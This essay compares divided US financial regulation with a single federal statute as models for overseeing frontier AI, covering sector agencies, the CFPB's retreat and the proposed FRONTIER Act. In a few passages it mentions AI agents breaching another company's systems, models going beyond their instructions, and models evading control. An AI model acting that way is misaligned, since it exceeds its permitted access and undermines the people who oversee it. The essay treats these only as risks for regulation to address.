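# Sector agencies or one AI statute: what divided US financial regulation predicts for the oversight of frontier AI

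## How the United States divides oversight of finance and of AI

The United States regulates most risky businesses one industry at a time. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and nine federal agencies, along with departments in every state, oversee banks, brokers, insurers and other financial firms. This approach, in which lawmakers divide oversight by industry or use, is called sectoral regulation. If a hospital or a bank starts using artificial intelligence, the agency that already oversees it can set terms for that use. A horizontal statute is a single law that applies to a technology in every industry that uses it. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example.

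Congress has yet to choose between leaving oversight of the most capable AI models to the sector agencies and passing a new federal law. Supporters of both approaches are predicting what happens when many bodies share responsibility for one kind of risk. Finance is a good place to test these predictions. The United States has divided oversight of finance more finely than that of any other industry, and the division dates from 1863, when Congress created a supervisor for national banks.

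Authority over finance is divided by activity, by the legal type of the firm, and between the federal government and the states. Legal type matters most. In *Who Regulates Whom?*, a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, Labonte (2023) explains that jurisdiction usually follows a firm's charter, the licence under which it operates. Different agencies can therefore regulate two similar firms under different rules. A new bank chooses its regulator when it chooses its charter, and the choice may barely affect what business it does.

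The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main attempt to divide oversight by activity instead. After the financial crisis, Congress created it in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act to oversee mortgages, credit cards and other consumer products across many kinds of company. Congress exempted car dealers, insurers and firms that register with the securities regulators. The states charter many banks and have regulated insurance almost alone for 150 years.

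### One company and its supervisors

A hypothetical holding company, a parent whose business is to own other financial firms, owns a national bank with $50 billion in assets, a broker-dealer that trades securities for customers and for itself, a swaps trading desk, and an insurer. (A swap is a contract in which two sides exchange payments tied to the value of something, such as an interest rate, without handing over the thing itself.) The table, based on Labonte, lists the regulators of each part.

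| Part of the company | Main supervisor | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Federal Reserve, the central bank | Examine the parent for financial soundness, as umbrella regulator of the group |
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Grant or revoke the charter, examine the bank, order it to stop unsafe practices |
| The bank's deposits | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insure each account up to $250,000, examine the bank, take it over if it fails |
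| The bank's consumer products | CFPB | Write consumer rules for all banks, examine those with more than $10 billion in assets |
| Broker-dealer | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a private body it oversees | Require registration and disclosure, police conduct, punish fraud |
| Swaps desk | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for most swaps, SEC for some | Require registration and reporting, set conduct and capital standards |
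| Insurer | State insurance departments | License the insurer, check that it can pay claims, regulate its policies and sales |

The table has no row for state banking departments because this bank has a national charter. If it had a state charter, the state's banking department would examine it alongside either the Federal Reserve, if the bank joined the Federal Reserve System, or the FDIC, if it did not.

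The powers in the right-hand column differ in strength as well as in subject. Bank regulators can order a bank to cut back its lending or sell assets, and they can enforce those orders by withdrawing its deposit insurance or seizing it. The SEC has no such power over broker-dealers. It requires them to keep some capital in reserve, so that a failing broker stops trading while it can still repay its customers. Labonte attributes the difference to who pays for failure. Taxpayers back bank deposits, so the government has an interest in how much risk a bank takes. Investors have few such guarantees, so the SEC mostly makes sure they know the risks rather than limiting them.

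The CFTC regulates interest-rate swaps, while the SEC regulates swaps that pay out if one named company defaults. The same traders on a swaps desk may deal in both, and if the desk sits inside the bank, the OCC has an interest too.

### Supervision and enforcement

Bank regulators use both supervision and enforcement. Supervision is continuing examination of a firm from inside, which lets the regulator catch problems while they are small. For example, an examiner might find that a bank's staff cannot say who approved a batch of large loans, before anyone has lost money. For more than a decade, the examiner's usual response was a "matter requiring attention", a confidential directive to fix the problem or face possible enforcement action. Enforcement punishes a firm after a violation, through fines, cease-and-desist orders, lawsuits and the loss of licences. Securities regulators more often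 investigate after someone has complained.

The distinction matters for AI because a regulator that can only enforce tends to act late. Congress had written no law for cryptocurrency, so federal agencies applied old rules to it, mostly by taking firms to court. According to Labonte, nothing stops a firm from issuing a new product until an agency brings a case, and cases take time and money to build, so the industry grew well ahead of the crackdown. Labonte also notes that because agencies must proceed case by case, one product could face an action while a similar one did not. Cryptocurrency is about as close a precedent for AI as finance offers, because it was a fast-growing technology governed by broad old statutes, with no examiners inside the firms.

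Supervision can also shrink without a change in the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) lists the same nine federal regulators that Labonte listed in 2023, but their scrutiny loosened in 2025 and 2026. According to *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, May 2026), examiners at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC may now issue matters requiring attention only for "material financial risks". For anything else, they can offer a nonbinding "observation". The unexplained loan approvals above might well get only an observation, since a lapse in controls is not in itself a material financial risk. The regulators say that examiners had become preoccupied with process and minor issues. Critics reply that larger problems often begin with lapses in control and governance.

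The FDIC and the OCC have also made significant staff cuts, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank prudential regulators Senate testimony*. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes the agencies' moves to let banks hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The FDIC's Senate testimony, *Update from the Prudential Regulators*, presents the agency's reform of supervision as "significant progress".

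The CFPB has pulled back furthest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the retreat in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026. The bureau closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has opened one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. Almost 40 percent of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026, and a plan to cut the workforce by 67 percent is in litigation. The bureau says it is reducing the burden on firms and respecting the limits of its authority. It also plans to give low priority to firms over which states have and use "ample authority", but it has not defined that phrase, so outsiders cannot tell which firms it means. It has also stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states.

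In December 2025, a member of Congress asked the heads of other agencies, in effect, who examines a very large bank for consumer protection if the CFPB does not. According to American Banker's *Bank regulators testify in House*, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve described responsibility for a "narrow set" of consumer rules at the state banks it oversees. Jonathan Gould said the OCC had no supervision authority, and Travis Hill said the FDIC covered certain consumer laws. These answers fit the statutes, which give most of this work at large banks to the CFPB. Together, they suggest that when the CFPB steps back, no other federal agency is responsible for much of the work.

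### Gaps, overlaps and unequal treatment

People who call American financial regulation fragmented often conflate gaps, overlap and unequal treatment. A gap is a risk that no regulator addresses, either because none has the power or because those with the power don't use it. Overlap means that two or more regulators have power over the same conduct. Unequal treatment means that similar firms face different rules, usually because their charters differ.

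These complaints lead to different predictions. Where agencies overlap, firms should face duplicate examinations and sometimes contradictory demands, and better coordination should help. Where treatment is unequal, firms should drift toward the lighter rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Gaps should lead to something worse, harm that no official was in a position to foresee. Coordination does little to fix gaps, because none of the agencies has the missing power.

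GAO's *Financial Regulation* (2016) is the fullest official study of the problem, and its examples are mostly of overlap and unequal treatment. Bank regulators used different examination methods and could reach different conclusions about whether an institution was sound. The SEC and the CFTC regulated similar firms, sometimes duplicating each other's work and sometimes treating firms inconsistently. Protection for insurance customers varied by state, and insurers paid more to comply. GAO also reported that regulators and others credited the regulatory structure with contributing to economic growth and stability.

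To judge the effects of fragmentation, GAO held four discussion groups with former regulators, industry and advocacy representatives, and experts. It also interviewed officials and reviewed its own earlier reports and those of other bodies. These methods are well suited to finding where authority overlaps, but weaker for judging how much harm the overlap does. GAO also did not ask the discussion groups to reach a consensus.

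Many of the problems it listed remain. GAO's main suggestion was that Congress consider reducing or better managing the fragmentation, and in February 2025 GAO still marked it as only partially addressed. In June 2026 the SEC and the CFTC were still asking the public how to align their separate rules on the collateral traders must post across stock and derivatives positions, as Law360's *SEC, CFTC Seek Input To Align Portfolio Margining Rules* reports.

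Overlap can be useful, though, because a second examiner may catch what the first one missed. According to the Miami Herald factbox, the Federal Reserve has now told its staff to rely to the "fullest extent possible" on other agencies' examinations when another agency is a bank's primary supervisor. That should spare banks some duplicate work, but it also makes a second examiner less likely to catch the primary supervisor's mistakes.

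GAO did find one large gap. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, the committee of regulators that Congress set up to spot threats to the whole system, can often only recommend action. But the number of regulators does not reliably predict gaps in oversight. In a blog post about the same study, GAO (2016) credited the Dodd-Frank Act with closing gaps in consumer protection and in previously unregulated markets, while leaving oversight spread across multiple federal regulators and hundreds of state agencies. So Congress can close a gap without reducing the number of regulators. A gap can also open without any change in the law, as the CFPB's retreat shows.

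Some gaps come from the way Congress divided authority. The CFTC has power mainly over derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset, and much less over the asset itself. This left it with little authority over the markets where people buy and sell cryptocurrency directly. The Clarity Act, a bill meant to settle the matter, stalled in Congress. By October 2026 the CFTC was trying to derive some authority from a provision in the Dodd-Frank Act, an approach that Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight* calls "creative" and that experts expect the states to scrutinise. So an agency can sometimes use an old power to fill a gap, but it does so late and at some legal risk.

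### Where a frontier developer fits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Several statutes and bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. This definition depends on how a company makes the model rather than on how people later use it, which creates a problem for sector agencies.

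Training produces a model's weights, a very large file of numbers. Before any customer sees the model, the developer tests it and may use it inside the company to write code or run experiments. Even at this stage, a thief could copy the weights. A model with access to the company's computers could go beyond its instructions and reach other people's systems. Staff who rely on the model to help build its successor could carry its flaws into the new one. None of these problems involves a patient, a borrower or an airline passenger, so no agency yet has its usual reason to step in.

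A frontier AI developer needs no federal charter to train a model, so it has no chartering agency and no resident examiners. Sector agencies do have some authority once a regulated firm buys the product. Labonte notes that bank regulators can restrict how banks use cryptocurrency even if they have no jurisdiction over cryptocurrency itself. Similarly, they can tell a bank how it may use a frontier model in lending. This lets them examine the bank, and perhaps the service it buys, but hardly a model still in training. For risks that arise during training, the federal government has some power to punish harm afterwards under general laws on fraud, hacking or unfair business practices, but it can do very little to inspect the model beforehand.

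*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that no federal law gives any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that one of them, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive framework for frontier AI oversight. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. Frontier developers are instead covered by three state laws, older agency powers that Congress wrote with other businesses in mind, and a voluntary accord.

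## The case for leaving AI to the agencies that know each industry

People who would leave AI to the existing agencies don't see the missing federal statute as much of a problem. They think a model does harm when somebody uses it for a particular purpose, so whoever already regulates that purpose should be responsible for preventing the harm. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues in *There Is No Master Regulator for All Human Decision-Making* (2023) that one regulator for all AI would make as little sense as one regulator for all human decisions, because harm is judged by very different criteria in consumer finance and healthcare.

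Hardly anyone would want to regulate a model that drafts marketing emails and gets one answer in fifty wrong, but the same error rate may kill people if the model decides which emergency patients can wait. In lending, who bears the errors may matter more than the average, since a lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law. A new AI regulator would have to learn these differences from scratch.

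American policy has long followed this reasoning. According to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, three administrations in a row regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology, consistent with a Stanford University panel's view that AI has no clear definition and raises different risks in different fields. The point about definitions is now somewhat weaker, because a law on frontier models can use the training threshold instead of defining AI.

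The most careful version of the argument comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that federal agencies already regulate virtually all the sectors where companies may deploy AI. It argues that using those agencies' existing powers would let policymakers respond sooner to new risks and draw on expertise the government already employs. CSET recommends this approach "at least in the near term". For each sector, it proposes listing the agency's existing powers, identifying which of them cover AI, and taking any gaps to Congress.

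In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice by which judges deferred to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, suggests that this makes existing powers more practical, because agencies won't have to spend limited resources on new regulatory processes that companies may then challenge in court. But the ruling also makes it riskier for an agency to stretch a decades-old statute to cover a new technology, because judges no longer defer to that kind of reading. A new law that spelled out the agency's powers would be safer.

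*AI Regulation*, an essay from the Stimson Center, another foreign-policy think tank, argues that AI is too varied for a single policy framework. The technology includes chatbots and tools for designing chemicals, and its possible harms include mass unemployment and new bioweapons. The essay uses the EU as a warning. The European Commission fell well behind in writing the detailed standards the EU's AI Act calls for, and in June 2025 a Commission vice-president suggested postponing enforcement of some parts. Americans who wait for a comprehensive law may spend years with no protection, whereas Congress can pass narrow laws now, as it did in 2025 with a law on intimate images published without consent.

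The Stimson Center includes state laws in the patchwork it defends, but the White House does not. Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the administration's March 2026 framework as nonbinding recommendations that warn against fragmented state regulation and ask Congress for targeted preemption, meaning that federal law would displace some state law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that earlier White House documents on AI set out strategy, while this one explicitly asks Congress to legislate. If Congress displaced state AI laws without replacing them, the sector agencies would have to do much more of the oversight, so it matters a good deal how well their powers fit the task.

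### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration's power over software depends on what the maker intends people to use it for. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device merely because it can discuss chest pain. If a company builds the same model into a product that diagnoses patients or directs their treatment, the product probably is one. The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, quotes the agency's own summary in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." (Generative AI, or GenAI, means models that produce text, images or other content.)

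The review a device needs before sale depends on its risk. Most low-risk devices go on sale without review. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, a route known as 510(k). If the device has no such predecessor, the maker can ask for a "De Novo" classification. High-risk devices need full approval, generally with clinical evidence. Once a device is on sale, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can inspect factories and order recalls.

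Language models have already gone through this system, at least in a limited role. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc through the 510(k) route. Innolitics describes it as a conversational model that interacts with the patient while a fixed medical protocol determines the decisions and a clinician supervises.

Congress excluded from review certain medical software that supports a professional's decision, provided the professional can independently check the basis for its recommendation. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that conversational models are hard to classify under this exclusion. A tool may open with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on.

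Updates were also awkward, because a maker that significantly changed a device generally had to apply again. The FDA solved this with the predetermined change control plan. The maker sets out the changes it expects and how it will test them, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, notes that the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for leaving AI to the sector agencies, because people who knew devices saw the problem early and solved it without waiting for a statute.

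Generative AI is proving harder to regulate. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA conceded that its usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs may be impractical when the range of both is so large (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It is considering an approach modelled on how doctors are licensed. A device would first undergo standardized tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device alongside real care without letting it affect patients. The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

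It is unclear how soon any of this could take effect. The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for review before sale fit existing processes but the ideas for monitoring after sale may need new powers. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance followed years later. Existing law does give the FDA jurisdiction now, but the agency is still working out how to use it on generative AI.

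### Cars and aircraft

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars, and each carmaker certifies that its own vehicles comply. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Its standards have traditionally covered things like brakes, lights and crash protection rather than how well software drives. Once cars are on sale, NHTSA looks for safety defects using complaints, crash data and reports from manufacturers. If it finds a defect, it can press the maker for a recall or order one, and the maker must fix the cars at no charge.

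In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes that involved automated driving or advanced driver assistance, a requirement it loosened in 2025. In August 2021 it also began investigating Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and delivered the fix as a software update. The update was quick, but the cars had stayed on the road during the more than two years of investigation before it. A system that waits for crashes can cope with a defect that appears in a few cars at a time, but it is much less suited to a flaw that one software update can put into a whole fleet on the same day.

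The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, must approve a new kind of aircraft before it can enter service. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and settles with the FAA which requirements the design must meet and how the company will prove that it meets them. Tests and analysis follow. Because the FAA has far too few engineers to check everything, it authorizes some of the manufacturers' own employees to make findings on its behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

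CSET chose aviation as its test case and concluded that the FAA's existing powers generally let it govern AI, both on board aircraft and in air traffic control. It found gaps in how the FAA uses those powers: how it gains confidence in software, tests systems, trains staff, licenses pilots, and handles cybersecurity and data. Engineers usually gain confidence in software by tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement and checking that the code meets it. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from code written line by line, so engineers often have nothing to trace.

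CSET expects every agency to face two further obstacles, a shortage of staff who understand AI and the lack of an agreed way to test it. It thought President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could help with both, but cautioned that the effect was not yet known. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Agencies do know their industries, but an expert in wing flutter may know very little about neural networks. If every agency needs the same scarce specialists, that is some reason to put them in one place.

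### Banks

Since 2011, bank regulators have had guidance on "model risk" that seems well suited to AI. Model risk is the danger that a bank relies on a faulty mathematical model, for instance to decide who gets a loan. The guidance describes how a bank should test a model before use, monitor it afterwards, and handle models it buys from vendors.

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced it. The new version, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers an old-fashioned credit-scoring formula but not a frontier model that does the same job. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring it.

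Despite the omission, generative AI remains subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to everything a bank does, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The regulators also said they would ask banks for information about their use of AI, but The Financial Express notes in *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* that such a request imposes no new rules. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

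In November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners reviewing how banks use generative and agentic AI. (A 2026 executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"; the framework also covers ordinary chatbots.) Its main principle is that controls could tighten as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This example supports regulating uses, because a regulator that looked only at model size would focus on the less dangerous system.

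Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, however, that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks. Examiners can use it to ask better questions, but they have less room than before to demand improvements. In August the OCC and the FDIC extended their focus on material financial risks to enforcement. Their rule, described in the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026), defines the "unsafe or unsound" practices they can act against.

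Still, bank examiners can ask questions before anything goes wrong. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have been asking banks about their use of advanced models. Their questions include whether a bank uses Chinese technology and whether it can control increasingly autonomous systems. State examiners are doing something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use.

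### One model in three industries

Suppose three companies license the same general-purpose model. A medical software firm builds it into a triage tool that tells emergency staff which patients to see first. A large national bank uses it to recommend which loan applications to approve. A carmaker puts it into a driver-assistance system. The table lists who has power over each use and over what the developer does with the model on its own premises.

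| Where the model is | Who can demand evidence | Who can stop it | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage tool | FDA, before sale, if the tool is a device that needs review | FDA, by refusing clearance or ordering a recall | FDA, through fines or the courts |
| Bank's credit decisions | OCC, at any examination; CFPB, on consumer law | OCC or CFPB, by order | OCC and CFPB; Justice Department for discrimination |
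| Driver assistance in a car | NHTSA, through crash reports and investigations | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | NHTSA, through fines |
| Training, before release | No sector agency | No sector agency | No sector agency |
| Developer's internal use | No sector agency | No sector agency | No sector agency |

Sector agencies do fairly well in the first three rows. Each use has at least one agency that can get evidence, halt the use and impose a penalty, and each agency looks for a different kind of harm. The bank, for instance, must be able to give rejected applicants specific reasons. This duty has no equivalent for cars, and a general AI regulator might well overlook it.

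Now suppose the developer sends all three customers an update that is better on average but more confident when information is missing. The triage tool gives low priority to a patient whose records are incomplete. The bank turns down more people with short credit histories. The car treats a half-hidden lane marking as if it were clear. The FDA may hear of the triage problem through injury reports, an OCC examiner may spot the lending problem at the next examination, and NHTSA may see the driving problem in crash data months later.

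Each agency can deal with what it finds, but none is looking for a common cause. The FDA has no reason to read bank examinations, which are confidential anyway. Even if officials shared their findings, they could only order the three customers to stop using the model or work around the flaw, and the developer could keep selling it to everyone else. The sector agencies are well placed to handle problems that come from a particular use, but they have to infer a problem in the model itself from its effects.

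The last two rows name no agency, because training and internal use fall outside every sector. This gap mattered in the summer of 2026. Anand and colleagues mention that rogue agents developed by OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents intensified the debate over AI oversight, but bank regulators could question only bankers.

### Reaching the developer through its customers

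Defenders of the sector approach have a good reply, which is that many of the developers' customers work in regulated industries. If an agency tells hospitals, banks or carmakers what evidence they must have before they use a model, those customers will require it in their contracts, and the developer will have to provide it or lose the business.

The case is most direct in banking, where regulators can examine a supplier's work themselves. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal regulators examine certain kinds of work that a bank hires an outside firm to do, including bookkeeping, accounting and statistical functions, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Scoring loan applications looks a lot like statistical work, but it is less clear whether the Act covers a general-purpose assistant that bank staff consult all day.

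An OCC examiner who used this power to visit the developer in the example could reasonably ask which version of the model scored which applications, how the developer protects applicants' data, and how much warning the bank gets before an update. The examiner would also have a fair case for seeing the test results behind the update. Security might justify broader questions, because a thief or a runaway agent inside the developer's network could reach the bank's data. But the power covers only work done for the bank, which doesn't include training next year's model or the developer's own use of an unreleased model to write code.

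The FDA has no comparable route, so it relies on the device maker. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health-care law firm Hall Render, explains that the underlying model may determine when a device refuses to answer and which version is running, yet the company that sells the device may have little access to information about the model. In its August paper, the FDA suggested that developers could voluntarily send it confidential files on their models, which device makers could then cite in their applications. The files would not authorize the model for any use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product is safe and effective. Innolitics quotes the FDA as recognizing that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

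The FDA also asked how device makers might learn of changes to a model they don't control, and Covington lists contracts and technical controls among the possibilities. How much a contract can achieve depends on the customer's bargaining power. A very large bank can probably get advance notice of updates and the right to stay on an older version for a while. A small medical software company that spends a few thousand dollars a month may have to accept the developer's standard terms. NHTSA has treated software as vehicle equipment since 2016, which might give it some authority over a supplier, but the carmaker is normally responsible for what it installs.

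The agencies would achieve more if they acted together. Suppose the FDA, NHTSA and the bank regulators all told companies to obtain the same test results and the same notice of changes from developers. A developer would find it cheaper to prepare one set of evidence for everybody, and small software companies would benefit from the bargaining power of big banks. That might catch the faulty update in the example before it reached any patients. It would also use purchasing contracts to create what amounts to a horizontal rule on developers, with no single agency responsible for checking the quality of the evidence.

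However well the agencies coordinated, their vendor rules would reach a developer only when it sold a model. A developer can train a model, use it for months and decide never to release it, and during that time there is no contract to attach a condition to. It can also turn down a demanding customer and continue its research. Vendor rules are therefore a promising way to supervise the models that companies buy, but they are poorly suited to supervising what developers do in the laboratory.

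Much of the case for the sector agencies still holds despite this. CSET's claim was about the sectors where companies deploy AI, and the agencies there do have real powers, even if they have been slow to use them on generative models. The Stimson Center objects to a single law that tries to cover everything, and prefers laws on specific problems. A narrow statute on the training and internal use of frontier models would be a law of that kind. These are strong arguments against an American copy of the EU's AI Act, but much weaker arguments against Congress regulating frontier developers.

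## The case for one federal statute on frontier AI

Sector agencies regulate frontier models mostly through the companies that buy them. Supporters of a statute want to put the legal duty on the developer, because only the developer can monitor a model during training and fix it for everyone at once.

That would justify a state law just as well. The case for a federal law is mainly about capacity, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock sets it out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the government may have to intervene heavily. Only the federal government has enough expertise and money to do so, and can realistically run high-stakes national security projects. It can't build the necessary skill in days or even months, so it should start now, before anyone knows how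 much it will need.

The office would be a form of insurance. The country risks paying for an office it underuses, but without one, officials would have to improvise if the dangers arrived. Bullock gives a recent example. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock takes no side on whether the decision was wise, but objects that the government seemed surprised, relied on powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process.

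A federal regulator could also demand more than a state law does. California requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Bullock points out that xAI complies with a bare-bones framework, and that California has no realistic way to make the company improve it. A federal regulator with the power to set minimum standards could require xAI to revise it.

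Passing a statute doesn't guarantee a competent regulator. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, has generally seemed sceptical about AI safety, but still thinks the legal structure is worth having in place for later. But in finance, the CFPB retreated even though it had a statute, examiners and a budget. A single federal office for frontier AI could retreat in the same way, perhaps with no other agency examining the companies.

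Nobody yet knows how to do some of the work of overseeing frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* starts from the same problem and argues for licensing private verifiers because the science has to develop fast. The missing methods are a reason to begin early, but they also mean that a new regulator's first judgments would probably be crude.

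### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft covered far more than frontier models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists provisions from several existing bills, on subjects such as fraud, the workforce and data-centre energy use.

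The frontier provisions would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, into something close to a regulator, with $100 million a year in authorized funding. CAISI would have overseen published safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. Bullock called this the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged the draft harmful overall because it would displace so much state law.

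In July the sponsors took the frontier provisions out of the draft, revised them and introduced them as a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would displace a narrower set of state laws than the draft would have. It also differs from the draft in four ways that affect how well the federal system would work.

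- **Regulator.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security replaces CAISI. The Commerce Secretary appoints this official.
- **Money.** The $100 million is gone. The bill provides for fees from larger developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.
- **Power to stop a model.** Under the June draft, the Washington Examiner article explains, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous. The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary order a halt directly.
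- **Whistleblowers.** The June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law, which Bullock considered a serious defect because legal work can also be dangerous. The July bill has no whistleblower protection at all.

The loss of funding matters most for Bullock's argument. The bill is supposed to build federal capacity but doesn't authorize a budget to hire anyone, though Congress could still provide money in a separate spending law.

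The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending there in September. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to amend and vote on it that month. He also wanted to add language on containing models in response to the Hugging Face breach (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan proposed revisions on November 19, so the July text may not be final. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

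### Three tiers of developer

The bill regulates catastrophic risk, which it defines by scale and by cause. The scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have contributed materially by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. (The weapons are chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber.)

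A developer's duties grow with its size. The bill measures revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
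| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire an independent verification organization |

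Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table, as Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* confirms.

An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, while an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange standard for an outside engineer to apply, because it requires estimating the model's benefits to society as well as its dangers.

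### A developer with $6 billion in revenue

Consider a developer that took in $6 billion over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It meets both financial tests for the top tier, so every duty in the table applies to it.

If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the main rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. By January 2028 the developer would have to register, publish its framework and hire an auditor. It would also need an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and that deadline could easily fall in late 2028. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power has no such delay.

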